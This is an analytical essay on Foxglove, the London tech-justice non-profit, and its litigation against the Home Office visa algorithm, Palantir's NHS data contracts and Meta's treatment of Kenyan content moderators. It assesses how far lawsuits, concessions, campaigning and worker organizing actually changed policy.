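# Foxglove's strategy of litigation, campaigning and worker organizing against Big Tech

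## What Foxglove is and what it means by tech justice

Foxglove is a small non-profit in London that takes governments and technology companies to court, campaigns against them, and helps people who work for those companies to organize. Cori Crider, Martha Dark and Rosa Curling founded it in June 2019. It has challenged Home Office software that sorted visa applications, Facebook's treatment of the workers who screen violent posts, the award of a National Health Service (NHS) data contract to the American firm Palantir and, more recently, the building of very large data centres. Foxglove calls the aim of this work "tech justice".

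### People, legal form and money

Foxglove is a community interest company, a British type of company whose assets must be used for a community purpose. It is "not a practising law firm", as Foxglove told applicants in its 2026 job advertisement *Director of Legal*, although Novara Media called it a law firm in 2020. Its staff find and steer cases, and partner law firms in several countries work on them.

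The government agency Companies House's register entry, *Foxglove Legal Community Interest Company*, shows that all three founders became directors on 14 June 2019. Curling, a solicitor, left the board five weeks later and returned in March 2021, which may be why early press profiles credit the founding to Crider and Dark alone. Crider stepped down in September 2024 and went on to work on anti-monopoly policy. Foxglove announced at the time that Dark and Curling would stay on as co-executive directors. Alix Dunn joined as a non-executive director. In July 2026 Foxglove advertised for someone to cover one of the two executive posts during a year's parental leave starting in December.

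Seven people worked at Foxglove in June 2024, two of them part-time. Its income for the year to that date was £1,286,684, according to its *Report and Accounts* (2025). Foundations and trusts gave 88 per cent of this, and members of the public gave £58,273, less than 5 per cent. The Ford Foundation gave £201,220, and three bodies in the Open Society network, which George Soros founded, gave £269,001 between them. Reserves of £304,628 would have covered just under three months of spending. Foxglove spent only £69,053 on legal expenses, compared with about £562,000 on pay and pensions and £220,850 on grants to partners, though some of the pay and grants presumably went on cases too. An accountant prepared these figures but did not audit them, as the law allows for a company of this size. Foxglove has since filed accounts to June 2025, according to the company listing *Foxglove Legal Community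 Interest Company*.

The NHS contract that Foxglove failed to keep from Palantir is worth £330 million, about 250 times Foxglove's income that year. An organization this small cannot outspend its opponents, so much depends on whether it is right about how to influence them.

### From drone strikes to algorithms

According to Foxglove's *Cori Crider*, Crider spent twelve years at Reprieve, a human-rights organization, before turning to technology. She led a team there that represented Guantánamo detainees and survivors of drone strikes. Dark had been head of operations at Reprieve and chief operating officer of the Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights in Britain.

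Crider's turn toward technology began in Yemen in 2014, as she recalled in Welcome to the Jungle's *This is how power is now exercised* (2020). She was interviewing people whose relatives had been killed by American drones and turned out to have had nothing to do with any armed group. Officials would have a SIM card and a record of the phone's activity, and if the pattern looked like a militant's, they could target the phone's owner. Citing leaked documents, Crider said the Obama administration did not know whom it had killed in the vast majority of strikes outside declared war zones. Her reaction was that "this is how power is now actually exercised". She left Reprieve in 2018, after a last case in which the prime minister, Theresa May, apologized for Britain's part in the kidnapping of a Libyan family. Crider and Dark began to discuss a new organization in January 2019 and had set it up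 five months later.

This history explains why the founders have repeatedly described their concern as power. Crider once told an interviewer that she was interested in power, not technology as such. Dark told the Joseph Rowntree Charitable Trust, one of Foxglove's funders, that "technology is the way power is now exercised". On this view, the drone programme mattered because an institution used data stripped of context to make the gravest possible decision about people, who could neither see the reasoning nor answer it. The sophistication of the software hardly mattered. Foxglove also objected to the Home Office's visa tool, which Dark described to Novara Media as little more than a "fancy flowchart".

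Crider also argues that technical language hides power. She told Novara Media that governments make political choices and "hide behind a curtain of technical neutrality". Companies do something similar when they credit their wealth to computation. In *Why I'm so keen to talk to Facebook content moderators*, she argued that the technology giants, like their industrial predecessors, rely on "mountains of human labour", which they keep at a distance by outsourcing the work or claiming that the workers are self-employed. This reliance on labour is why Foxglove, an organization concerned with algorithms, came to support warehouse pickers.

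### What tech justice means

Foxglove states its aim most fully in *Who We Are*, which says that corporations and powerful states abuse technology to enrich themselves and entrench their power. Foxglove wants a future in which "these abuses are stopped" and the benefits of technology "are shared fairly". So tech justice is partly about distribution, meaning who gains and who loses, and partly about domination, meaning who can impose a system on whom. Foxglove also wants tech workers and their unions to have a strong voice, and innovation to put "care, community and a liveable planet" ahead of surveillance and profit.

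Foxglove is not hostile to technology. In the European AI Fund's 2022 *Interview with Martha Dark, Foxglove*, Dark said that anyone could see the benefits of the past twenty years' advances, but that the problem was their unfair distribution and the scope for abuse by the powerful.

This definition is loose, however. Foxglove gives no measure of a fair share and no test for telling abuse apart from hard bargaining or a policy it dislikes. In practice, its cases define the term, and they have come to cover more subjects. Dark, writing for the funder Luminate in 2022 or 2023, named two areas of work, public-sector algorithms and the power of platforms. Foxglove's *Areas of Work* now lists four: government algorithms, the size of Big Tech, justice for tech workers, and NHS data. Its work on data centres has since added carbon emissions, energy and water. A concern with power can cover all of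 these, which helps Foxglove campaign but makes it harder to judge whether a campaign has succeeded.

Tech justice is easier to define by comparing it with three similar ideas. One is AI ethics by voluntary code, in which companies and experts agree on principles that companies then apply to themselves. Crider sat through conferences of this kind before 2019 and found them "too consensus-driven" and cut off from the people the systems affected. She told Novara Media she had concluded that "someone just needs to sue these people". Unlike a voluntary code, a court order binds a defendant who objects. But a court can enforce only existing law, while a code can go beyond it. Dark welcomed the British government's algorithmic transparency standard as a positive step in 2022, while it was still voluntary.

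Another idea close to tech justice is privacy as individual choice, which treats consent as the remedy for misuse of data. Each person reads the terms and accepts or refuses. Foxglove uses this idea. It helped to launch a claim over YouTube's collection of children's data, and it demands that no NHS data go to commercial companies without patients' consent. But consent does not address every problem Foxglove takes on. Pupils whose exam grades came from an algorithm in 2020 could not opt out. A patient who opts out of a health database protects one record but does not affect which company runs the system for everyone else. Dark's stated aim for NHS data was that it remain "a public asset used for public good", which is a claim about collective ownership and control.

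Foxglove needs transparency because, as Dark told the European AI Fund, "we can't challenge what we can't see". She noted that the Home Office had used its visa tool since 2015, but outsiders did not learn of it until 2019. Transparency is not enough, however, because a government could publish every line of a discriminatory system and keep using it. Crider told Novara Media that transparency was only the beginning of the conversation about justice. For Dark, the long-term question was "whether these systems should be used at all, and on what terms".

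### The theory of change

A theory of change is an organization's account of how it expects its actions to produce the result it wants. Together, Foxglove's statements about its method form a chain of claims.

The argument starts from a pessimistic premise. "Tech corporations and powerful states won't build the fair tech future themselves", according to *Who We Are*, so people must demand it. The reasoning is presumably that whoever profits from an arrangement has little reason to end it. Taken literally, the premise is too strong, since British officials did draw up that transparency standard, though only after several lawsuits. Foxglove needs only the weaker claim that voluntary reform tends to stop when it starts to mean losing money or control.

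Foxglove goes to court because courts, "for all their flaws", "can still hold power to account". A judge's order does not depend on the defendant's goodwill or, in principle, on the size of the claimant's budget. Foxglove also says it is "keenly aware this approach is not right for every problem", though it does not say which problems. One obvious limit is that a harmful practice can be lawful. The people it hurts may also be too frightened to put their names to a claim, or may learn of the practice too late to bring one.

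Foxglove uses its court cases to campaign as well as to win rulings. Litigation brings documents into the open and gives a dry subject a human claimant, and Foxglove builds campaigns around both. Foxglove's *Digital Campaigner*, a job advertisement from August 2026, includes among the duties to "generate public pressure at critical points in Foxglove's cases". In the dispute over A-level grades in 2020, a student's legal challenge ran alongside street protests and a petition with hundreds of thousands of signatures. Such publicity makes it more damaging for a defendant to fight on, even with a decent legal argument. It also makes it very hard to tell afterwards whether legal or public pressure decided the outcome.

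Foxglove does not expect lawsuits and publicity to be enough against the largest companies. Dark told the European AI Fund that the founders had all believed from the start that "tech worker power" offered "a major strategic check" on the platforms. A company that can pay damages and carry on still needs people to do its work. Beyond the workforce, Dark said, "change can only be accomplished by a large movement". She said the law "has a role to play in that", as do political action to make breaking up the technology giants a popular cause and a mass movement against their reach into private life and their treatment of workers. Foxglove held the same view four years later, when its *Co-Executive Director (parental leave cover)* called for a candidate who would know that "court wins alone don't create lasting change".

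This is the least developed part of the theory. Foxglove does not say how large the movement must be or how a list of supporters would become one. Foxglove's *Funding* mentions hundreds of individual donors, and Foxglove counts tens of thousands of people who have told the government that they want Palantir out of the NHS. Those are good numbers for a staff of seven, but far short of a mass movement.

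Politicians are at the end of the chain, and they can write rules that outlast any one case. Foxglove's *Policy and Campaigns Advisor* describes the task as making sure the public and its representatives are "armed with the facts" against an army of industry lobbyists. This creates some tension, because Foxglove asks the state to restrain companies while accusing it of abusing technology itself. The two positions can be compatible if voters push hard enough, or if ministers who defend their own software are more willing to regulate somebody else's.

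Palantir's work for the NHS shows how Foxglove combines legal action with campaigning and lobbying, and how slowly this can bring change. In 2020 Foxglove and the news site openDemocracy used legal action to force the release of the first contracts, which had been secret. Foxglove and its supporters then campaigned and lobbied MPs, but the government still gave Palantir the £330 million contract. By November 2026, according to Foxglove's *Email your MP*, ministers had begun a process that could remove the company by 2029, but had also extended its contract by two years. Foxglove credited its supporters with having "got this far" and asked them to press MPs for publication of the new terms.

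### Suing a government and suing a company

Most of Foxglove's cases against the British state use judicial review, a court procedure for testing whether a public body acted lawfully, not whether its decision was wise. A claimant might argue that a department exceeded its powers, discriminated, or skipped a step the law required. If the claimant wins, the court can strike the decision down, but the department is often free to decide again and may lawfully reach the same result. A public body that defends its decision in court also has to explain it candidly and disclose the relevant evidence. Crider told Novara Media that this made judicial review "much more useful" than freedom of information requests, which the government felt able to ignore.

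Many such cases end before judgment because the defendant concedes. The claimant gets a result quickly and without the risk of losing, but no judge rules on the law, so there is no precedent that later courts must or may follow. Foxglove sometimes blurs the difference between a concession and a precedent. In *Our impact and success*, Foxglove recounts how the government conceded a challenge to a data centre in Buckinghamshire days before the hearing, having admitted "a serious logical error" over environmental measures that were not legally binding. Foxglove says that this "established a precedent", but it set no legal precedent because no court had decided the point. The admission may well make planning officials more careful, but another government could argue the opposite next time.

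Judicial review does not cover a company's ordinary business decisions, so a claimant has to show that the company broke a duty owed to them, for instance under employment, negligence or data protection law. If the company outsourced the work, the parties may first dispute whether it is the right defendant, and if it is based abroad, whether the local courts can hear the case. A company can also settle with the people who sued without changing its business, whereas a government department that concedes usually changes its policy for everyone. Foxglove can get around these obstacles by complaining to a competition regulator or by challenging the permission a company needs from a public body, as it did in Buckinghamshire.

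Dark wrote for Luminate that Foxglove had "yet to lose a case against the government over a discriminatory algorithm", but that reining in Big Tech was "more challenging".

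## How court cases are meant to change government policy

Crider cared less about winning every case than Dark's remark might suggest. "Our objective is never about winning the case," she told an interviewer in early 2021. "Our objective is to change society." She wanted to make the conduct of the ministers and executives she sued more expensive and more damaging to their reputations, until "the political calculus tips". She did not expect to persuade them, and she thought Foxglove could lose some cases and still succeed.

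Court cases are meant to help partly by forcing disclosure. In 2020, a lawsuit forced the government to release the first contracts for the NHS's pandemic data store, after it had refused Foxglove's freedom of information requests for them. According to Crider, the release came hours before the two sides were due in court.

A case also makes it harder for the government to continue a policy. Legal fees are trivial for a ministry, so the pressure is presumably mostly political. Ministers have to defend the policy in public, and officials may have to scrap a system they have already paid for. By the hearing date, government lawyers must also decide whether they can defend the policy in front of a judge. Several of Foxglove's opponents gave way at about that point, in disputes over the Covid contracts, the visa tool and, years later, a data centre in Buckinghamshire.

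Lawsuits are also meant to influence the government through press coverage. A case gives reporters an opponent and a court date, and Foxglove adds a slogan. It described the Home Office's visa tool as "speedy boarding for white people", a phrase that spread much further than an explanation of risk ratings would have. The Digital Freedom Fund, which helped pay for that case, thinks the publicity probably influenced the Home Office, though as a funder it has some interest in thinking so. The drawback is that Foxglove has to tell the story publicly, and often use it to raise money, before the other side has disclosed the facts.

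### How Foxglove chooses its cases

Foxglove does not appear to publish criteria for taking a case, unlike Good Law Project, another British group that sues ministers. Good Law Project requires legal merit plus at least one further feature, such as "actual or latent public or political interest in the issue", and asks supporters to hold it to the list. Foxglove's closest equivalent is a promise, in *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm*, to monitor government systems and work out which it is "best placed to challenge". The rest of this account is a reconstruction from what the founders have said and which cases they took.

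Foxglove's lawyers want law that a court can enforce, and they seem to prefer ordinary domestic law to human-rights arguments. Crider told the podcast Computer Says Maybe that in her earlier national-security work she and her colleagues "almost never used" human-rights law, because they tended not to win with it. She thought conservative judges responded better to the common law and Magna Carta. Foxglove's cases against the government have likewise relied on equality law, data protection law and the old common-law rule against irrational decisions.

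Foxglove also works with a person or group the policy affects. It worked with a migrants' charity, the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), on the visa case, a student on the exam case and a coalition of disabled people on the benefits case. These partners often know things that Foxglove does not. In the visa case, JCWI provided expertise in immigration law, while Foxglove provided expertise in technology.

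The founders also look for a gap nobody else is filling, and they like to be first. Foxglove billed a later claim about ministers' use of disappearing messages as the first ever lawsuit against "government by WhatsApp". Being first makes a better story, but it also means there is less settled law to support the claim, so these preferences can conflict.

### The visa streaming tool

The visa case fits the pattern best. The tool came to public attention after lawyers saw it while visiting Sheffield's visa processing centre, according to Computer Weekly's *Immigrants’ rights campaigners take Home Office to court over visa algorithm*. Foxglove and JCWI then spent a long time extracting information about it. Curling, who was not on Foxglove's board at the time, worked on the case at the law firm Leigh Day.

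The Home Office used software it called a "streaming tool" to rate each application red, amber or green according to how much scrutiny the application needed. Caseworkers had to spend longer on red applications and justify any approval to a more senior officer. About 99.5 per cent of green applications succeeded, compared with 48.59 per cent of red ones, according to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020).

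The Home Office kept a list of "suspect" nationalities, and anyone from a country on it automatically got a red rating. For everyone else, nationality could still combine with other factors to produce a red or amber rating. The Home Office admitted in a letter to Foxglove that nationality was a factor, but it never disclosed the weights or named the countries on the list.

A country could get onto the list by accumulating "adverse events", which included visitors overstaying or working illegally as well as refused visas. The tool's ratings could therefore feed back into the list used to produce them.

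An invented example shows the effect. Suppose officials list any country with more than 100 adverse events per 1,000 applications. One year Country A has 110 and Country B has 90, a difference that could easily be chance. Country A goes on the list and its next 1,000 applications all get a red rating. If caseworkers refuse half of them, which is close to the real rate for red applications, Country A now has 500 adverse events, even if every visitor it sends behaves perfectly. It stays on the list, and the same thing happens the following year. Country B may have exactly the same sort of applicants and never be listed at all. (How strong the real loop was depends on details the Home Office kept to itself.)

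Foxglove and JCWI argued first that the tool discriminated unlawfully by nationality. The Equality Act 2010 forbids such discrimination but lets ministers authorize closer scrutiny of visa applications from particular countries, and the Home Office had such an authorization. Foxglove and JCWI replied that it covered only "more rigorous examination", while the ratings were influencing the decisions themselves, because a caseworker who sees a red flag looks for reasons to refuse. Second, they argued that the feedback loop made the results irrational, since the tool treated applicants as high risk partly because it had done so before. They also said the Home Office had failed to carry out a required data protection assessment.

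The irrationality argument looks strong, but the evidence that the tool swayed decisions is more mixed. The claimants pointed to the gap in success rates, but a tool that sorted applications perfectly by merit would also produce a gap. They also cited a 2017 report by the immigration inspector, which, according to the UK Human Rights Blog, said the tool had become a "de facto decision-making tool". Computer Weekly, citing a 2016 report from the same inspector, mentions only a risk of this. The Home Office insisted that it used the tool "only" to allocate applications and that caseworkers made the decisions.

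On 3 August 2020, government lawyers wrote that the Home Office would stop using the tool "pending a redesign", which it aimed to finish by 30 October, and would ignore nationality in the meantime. They denied that the tool was discriminatory. Foxglove calls this the first successful judicial review of a British government algorithm. The claimants did get the tool switched off, but the government withdrew before the court could carry out the review.

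### Exam grades and benefit fraud

Two weeks later the government dropped its A-level grading algorithm, but the lawsuit's contribution to that decision is much harder to isolate. Ministers had cancelled exams because of the pandemic and used a statistical model to award grades. The model drew on past results and treated small classes differently, and state-school pupils fared worse. Foxglove supported a claim by Curtis Parfitt-Ford, a student from Ealing in west London whose petition coincided with street protests.

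Novara Media reported that the government retreated because of what the legal challenge revealed about the model. At the time, Foxglove shared the credit in *We’ve made some good progress on challenging unfair government algorithms* with Parfitt-Ford, the hundreds of thousands who signed or gave money, and "the many other groups" that spoke out. Foxglove's account seems more accurate, since Scottish ministers had abandoned a similar scheme the week before, after protests there and without a lawsuit from Foxglove. The legal threat may still have sped up the retreat, particularly as the government had just backed down over visas, but the episode is weak evidence that litigation was the deciding factor.

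In December 2021 Foxglove (2021) announced that it was supporting the Greater Manchester Coalition of Disabled People in a case against the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). It alleged that a secret algorithm was forcing disabled people into "gruelling and invasive" benefit fraud investigations, and described claimants living in "fear of the brown envelope". The case had a sympathetic client, a secretive department and a story that was easy to follow. The two groups set out to raise £5,000 from the public.

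After three years of inquiries, Foxglove concluded that the algorithm was probably not doing what Foxglove had alleged. The software gives each claimant a risk score, but caseworkers do not see the score. They receive a randomized mix of high- and low-scoring cases, and a human reviews every one. Foxglove closed the case and told donors they could ask for a refund.

Foxglove deserves credit for publishing this. But the finding rests heavily on the department's own description, and Foxglove did not explain why the DWP would calculate a score that no caseworker uses. Foxglove still suspects that other DWP algorithms treat disabled people unfairly. That is plausible, since Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported bias in the department's use of AI against fraud. Still, the case shows the risk of publicizing a claim before learning the facts.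 Foxglove pressed for disclosure and learned how the system operated, which removed the grounds for suing. By then, its account of the "secret algorithm" had been circulating for years. Foxglove says the DWP could have avoided this by publishing the facts before it used the software, and that seems right.

### NHS data and Palantir

The dispute over NHS data is the longest test of the theory. After the first contracts became public in 2020, the government gave Palantir a two-year deal worth £23 million. One clause allowed the company's work to extend "far beyond the response to the Covid-19 pandemic", according to the BBC's *Palantir*. In February 2021 openDemocracy, supported by Foxglove, sued over the failure to consult the public.

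At the end of March the two sides disagreed about how the case had ended. Foxglove's *Success! UK government concedes lawsuit over £23m NHS ‘data deal’* announced that the government had "caved". It said the government had promised to consult the public before Palantir used the data store for anything other than Covid, to do a new data protection analysis before any expansion, and to ask patient juries about the company's long-term role. NHS England told the BBC that it had paused nothing and would have made the proper checks anyway, and that openDemocracy had dropped a "completely spurious claim".

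Sources close to the deal told the New Statesman that NHS England had arranged the juries before anyone sued. Dark replied that officials had not mentioned this in months of legal correspondence, and she invited them to publish the letters. Foxglove accepted that NHS England had already agreed to consult the public about patient data, but said it was new that wider use of the data store would depend on the result. That is a real gain, but much narrower than the headline, and Palantir kept its contract.

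A few months later, Foxglove and its partners fought a plan to collect patients' records from family doctors. CrowdJustice's *Stop the plans to centralise NHS health data without consent*, a fundraising appeal, warned that the records of everyone in England would start moving to a central database on 23 June 2021. The government halted the plan. Foxglove says it forced the halt, but again there was also a wide campaign against the plan, and no court gave a judgment.

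In November 2023 NHS England chose a group of companies led by Palantir for a bigger project, the Federated Data Platform, a £330 million contract that Foxglove had tried to stop. Within days Foxglove and three groups of patients, doctors and pensioners launched a legal challenge. They argued in Foxglove's *Legal action launched* that the platform had no legal basis unless the government went back to parliament. Foxglove called the platform the largest centralization of health data in NHS history. This is contestable, because the platform connects existing datasets without copying them all into one place, and each hospital trust controls its own version (Powell 2026, *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?*, House of Commons Library). The contract began in March 2024 despite the challenge.

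Litigation did produce more disclosure. NHS England first published the contract with 417 of its 586 pages blacked out. Good Law Project's *A win in the fight for transparency over Palantir’s NHS data contract* (2024) reports that it released a fuller version after legal action. But in 2026 Foxglove got its most useful evidence from freedom of information requests, which Crider had dismissed six years earlier.

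Palantir and NHS England had been saying that the platform led to 100,000 extra operations. Foxglove's head of strategy asked for the figures behind this claim for each hospital trust. NHS England (2026) received the request on 16 April and answered on 2 June, apologizing for the delay. *How we revealed NHS England claims about Palantir’s FDP delivering benefit* (Squirrell, 2026) explains how officials counted the extra operations. They took each trust's average weekly operations in the six months before it adopted the tool, multiplied that by the number of weeks since, and counted anything above the result as extra. By this method, 13 of the 41 trusts had done fewer operations than expected, with a combined shortfall of 9,073.

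That does not show the platform reduced operations, and Squirrell did not claim it did. The national figure would still be well above zero without the 9,073. The more serious flaw is the lack of a comparison group, since hospitals without the tool may also have been doing more operations.

On 6 June NHS England added a sentence to its website saying that it could not draw conclusions about cause and effect. It told the Office for Statistics Regulation that it did this partly because of numerous information requests, according to the regulator's *NHS England Federated Data Platform (FDP)*. In July, after complaints from Foxglove and others, the regulator said it expected ministers' figures to be clear and accurate, and NHS England agreed to label such comparisons properly and to prepare a schedule for publishing results by trust. The findings were milder than Foxglove's description of them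 as "damning". The regulator was satisfied that NHS England's statisticians were independent, and recorded NHS England's point that its earlier wording had never claimed to prove causation.

This mattered because the contract was coming up for renewal. According to NHS England's *Contract explainer*, NHS England was committed only until March 2027, with options to extend by two years and then by one year twice. Two parliamentary committees urged ministers to end the contract in March 2027. On 16 November 2026 the health minister James Frith told MPs that Palantir would stay until 2029 and that the NHS would open a competition for a new contract in the second half of 2027. Palantir welcomed the news. Frith did not say whether the company could bid, Stan (2026) reported in *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now*.

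Campaigners disagreed about whether they had won. Good Law Project's *WIN* (2026) credited health workers, local groups and patients as well as organizations. Foxglove's Hegarty (2026), in *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029*, was more cautious about the result but gave Foxglove and its partners more of the credit, arguing that without them ministers would have "rubber-stamped" the contract months earlier. The contract's terms suggest a smaller victory. It already provided for a two-year extension, which ministers granted Palantir in full. Campaigners may have won the promise of a new competition in place of the last two one-year options. According to Good Law Project, Frith also repeated in the Commons a figure that the regulator had criticized, so the embarrassment of July had not stopped ministers from using it.

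Information requests and lawsuits seem to work better together than Crider's comparison implied. A request costs little, and campaigners can sue if officials refuse it. In November 2026, Good Law Project and the news outlet Democracy for Sale were in the High Court seeking briefing documents on Palantir that health ministers had refused to release (Good Law Project, *We’re in court to make ministers come clean on Palantir*, 2026).

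### What a concession leaves behind

The main objection to Foxglove's approach is that its best results against the government are concessions, which set no precedent and leave a department free to build another tool. Ministers can also control which cases reach judgment by giving way where their position is weak and fighting where it is strong. Claimants can do little about this, because courts usually see no point in ruling on a policy that no longer exists. A Court of Appeal ruling, by contrast, binds lower courts. In the *Bridges* case, days after the Home Office gave way on visas, that court ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because the force had not done enough to check it for bias.

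The Home Office's later conduct supports the objection. Public Law Project's *Digital, AI and algorithms* records the department's refusal to explain a secret algorithm for detecting sham marriages. Foxglove has since criticized a Home Office language-model tool used in asylum cases, which gave wrong or incomplete information almost one time in ten. Both tools differ from the visa system, and the asylum tool's fault is inaccuracy rather than a list of suspect nationalities. Still, the visa case did not lead the department to let outsiders examine its systems before using them.

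Foxglove largely accepts this. "We absolutely do not want to have to repeatedly sue about this," Crider said in 2021. She wanted controls "before this tech even gets used", and pointed to Amsterdam and Helsinki, which had set up public registers explaining what their algorithms do and who is responsible. In 2020, Foxglove had already asked the government to go further than a register by explaining and justifying any system affecting thousands of people before using it, telling them when an algorithm had influenced an important decision about them, and giving them a clear route to redress.

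These are sensible demands, and meeting them would have spared both sides three years on the benefits case. But a judge hearing a challenge to one visa tool cannot order the government to create a national register. Foxglove's cases can only make ministers more willing to create one, by making secrecy more burdensome. So far, the burden has been light enough that departments have continued to accept it.

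## Workers as a check on technology companies

Foxglove's successful cases against ministers work by making a policy too costly to defend. A company the size of Meta can absorb large costs, so Foxglove also looks to workers it cannot easily do without.

The argument that workers can act as a check on technology companies starts from the companies' dependence on their labour. When users report a violent video, somebody may have to watch it and decide whether to remove it. Facebook relied on a single outsourcing firm to do most of this work for Africa, as Hellerstein reported in *In Nairobi’s Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (2023). AI companies need similar labour to label the examples that models learn from.

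Moderators do an indispensable job, which should let them bargain hard, but most cannot, and Foxglove blames outsourcing and secrecy. *Kenya*, by the Dutch research group SOMO, explains that Meta gets its Kenyan moderators and data labellers through outsourcing firms. A moderator who wants a raise has to ask a contractor whose budget depends on its client, and the client can reply that it is not the moderator's employer. Non-disclosure agreements make it risky for moderators to describe their conditions to anyone outside.

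Foxglove hopes that lawsuits can remove both obstacles. Evidence given in court makes working conditions public, and a judge can rule that the parent company owes the workers an employer's duties. The workers could then bargain with a company that has the money to meet their demands, and a union strong enough to strike could make it change its behaviour.

That last step needs more argument than Foxglove gives it. Unions mostly bargain over pay and conditions, and a company could meet all their demands and still collect as much data and dominate as many markets. Moderators and users share some interests, since rested, well-trained moderators presumably make fewer mistakes, but a union won't necessarily want what Foxglove wants.

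### Daniel Motaung's case

In February 2019 Facebook announced its first content review centre in sub-Saharan Africa, a Nairobi office run by the Californian outsourcing firm Sama. Sama recruited Daniel Motaung from South Africa that year. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta & Sama lawsuit (re poor working conditions & human trafficking, Kenya)* reports that, according to his lawyers, Sama advertised for "call centre agents" and similar jobs without warning applicants about disturbing content. Motaung was later diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder and severe depression.

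He led more than 100 colleagues in an attempt to organize, and Sama fired him the same year. Sama said he had bullied and coerced other workers and had put its relationship with Meta, Facebook's parent company, at "great risk". This shows how anxious a contractor can be about its contract when workers start to organize, though it does not show that Meta wanted him fired.

Motaung and other Sama workers spoke publicly in TIME magazine in February 2022, describing trauma and pay as low as $1.50 an hour, according to the research site MediaWell. Motaung sued Meta and Sama afterwards, in May, with Foxglove's support. A month after he filed, the companies' lawyers asked the court to stop him talking to the press, arguing that he might prejudice the case, as Nothias recounts in *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*. About 80 non-profits publicly supported him.

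Motaung alleges forced labour, human trafficking and union-busting, among other breaches of the Kenyan constitution. He wants compensation for current and former moderators, the same pay scale and health care as Meta's staff, protection for union activity and an independent audit of the Nairobi office. Sama called the allegations "inaccurate and disappointing". Meta's lawyers replied that the company "was not and has never been his employer" and that Kenyan courts had no power over it because it was not registered there. Motaung's side answered that Sama was Meta's agent, because moderators worked inside Facebook's systems and Meta's software tracked their screen time.

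In February 2023 the labour court refused to drop Meta from the case, and the Court of Appeal upheld that decision in September 2024. The courts had taken more than two years to decide where Motaung could sue.

### The layoffs and the "true employer" ruling

In January 2023 Sama announced it was leaving content moderation and would make its Facebook moderators redundant. Majorel, a Luxembourg outsourcing firm, was to take over the work for Meta. In March, 43 moderators sued all three companies, and more than 130 others later joined them. They alleged that the redundancy was a sham to punish them for Motaung's claim, and that Meta had told Majorel not to hire anyone from Sama. Sama said it had abolished every moderation job because it was leaving that business. Majorel said it alone decided whom to recruit and that Sama's moderators were not the only qualified people in the region.

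Press reports differ widely on the amount of money at stake. ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court* gives $1.6 billion, while Nation.Africa's *Kenyan judge declines to suspend case against Facebook* gives 25.9 billion shillings, which is closer to $200 million.

On 2 June 2023 Justice Byram Ongaya ruled that Meta was the moderators' "primary or principal" employer and Sama merely its agent. Although the contracts bore Sama's name, he based his decision on who controlled the work. Meta owned the work, provided the digital workspace, set the rules, supervised performance with its own tools and calculated the pay. Sama recruited and trained people and supplied a building. Until the full trial, Ongaya ordered the companies to stop the layoffs, extend expiring contracts, provide proper psychiatric care and protect migrant moderators from deportation.

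Foxglove (2023) wrote that the ruling could "blow a hole" in the whole outsourcing model if the court confirmed it in the main case. Foxglove soon stopped mentioning this important condition. By December, Dark was telling reporters that "Meta can no longer hide behind outsourcers", according to DW's *Kenya*.

The Court of Appeal set aside the interim ruling "in its entirety" on 20 September 2024 (Kenya Law's *Samasource EPZ Limited t/a Sama v Meta Platforms, Incorporated & 186 others* (2024)). A judge dealing with a temporary order should ask only whether the claimants have a serious case and would suffer harm that money could not repair. Ongaya had decided contested facts before hearing the evidence, which the appeal judges called "a grave error". They left it to the trial to decide whether Sama was the real employer and whether the layoffs were lawful.

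On the same day, the same three judges dismissed Meta's jurisdictional challenge to both cases (Kenya Law's *Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others* (2024)). The moderators could therefore take Meta to trial, but without the finding that would have made the trial easier. Foxglove still lists the "true employer" ruling among its achievements as the first of its kind in the world, without mentioning the appeal. In the same list, it states as fact that the layoffs were unlawful. Nothias's overview also omits the reversal.

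The orders seem to have given the moderators little even while they were in force. A speaker at a Tech Policy Press discussion said that Sama and Meta ignored the orders, although the labour court declined in December 2023 to hold Meta in contempt. The orders may also have hurt other workers. Majorel's lawyer told the appeal judges that the company had cut more than 200 of its own staff because the orders kept it from moderating. That is an opponent's account, but a court that freezes a contract does put at risk the jobs that depend on it.

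Mediation failed in the autumn of 2023. The moderators' lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, said the companies had been "buying time". Meta then tried to take the jurisdiction question to the Supreme Court, and the labour court refused to pause the moderators' case in the meantime. Justice Nduma Nderi was due to rule in both cases on 12 February 2026 but postponed the rulings without setting a new date, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). That November, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026) still described Meta's responsibility as disputed.

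### From a lawsuit to a union

In May 2023, between the layoffs and Ongaya's ruling, more than 150 moderators who had worked on Facebook, TikTok, YouTube and ChatGPT met in Nairobi. Foxglove, which co-hosted the meeting, says they "resolved to form" Africa's first moderators' union. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya* says they did form one, with support from the Communications Workers' Union of Kenya. Neither describes any agreement the union has won from a company.

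The meeting is probably the best evidence that a lawsuit can help people to organize. Motaung's case gave moderators from rival platforms a common story and a lawyer. For Sama's moderators, though, it came late. Sama had stopped moderating for Facebook that March, so they had no work to withhold. (Foxglove has done similar organizing in Europe, where it helped moderators to tell their stories in the Irish parliament and co-hosted a summit in Germany.)

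Organizing may instead be what makes lawsuits possible. SCL's *Below the Filter*, an article on moderators' employment rights, argues that without an organized workforce, workers may decide that suing for employee status is not worth the cost or the harassment. This account fits Motaung's history better than Foxglove's sequence does, since he had organized his colleagues long before he sued.

In *Labour Movements and the Effectiveness of Legal Strategy* (2022), the legal scholar Jack Meakin asks three questions that are useful for judging such cases: whether a movement has a legal argument that a court can recognize, whether state institutions can act on it, and what happens to the movement's political aims once lawyers translate them into law. Meakin does not treat these as conditions that every successful case must meet, and notes that a movement can lose in court and still gain publicity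 and solidarity.

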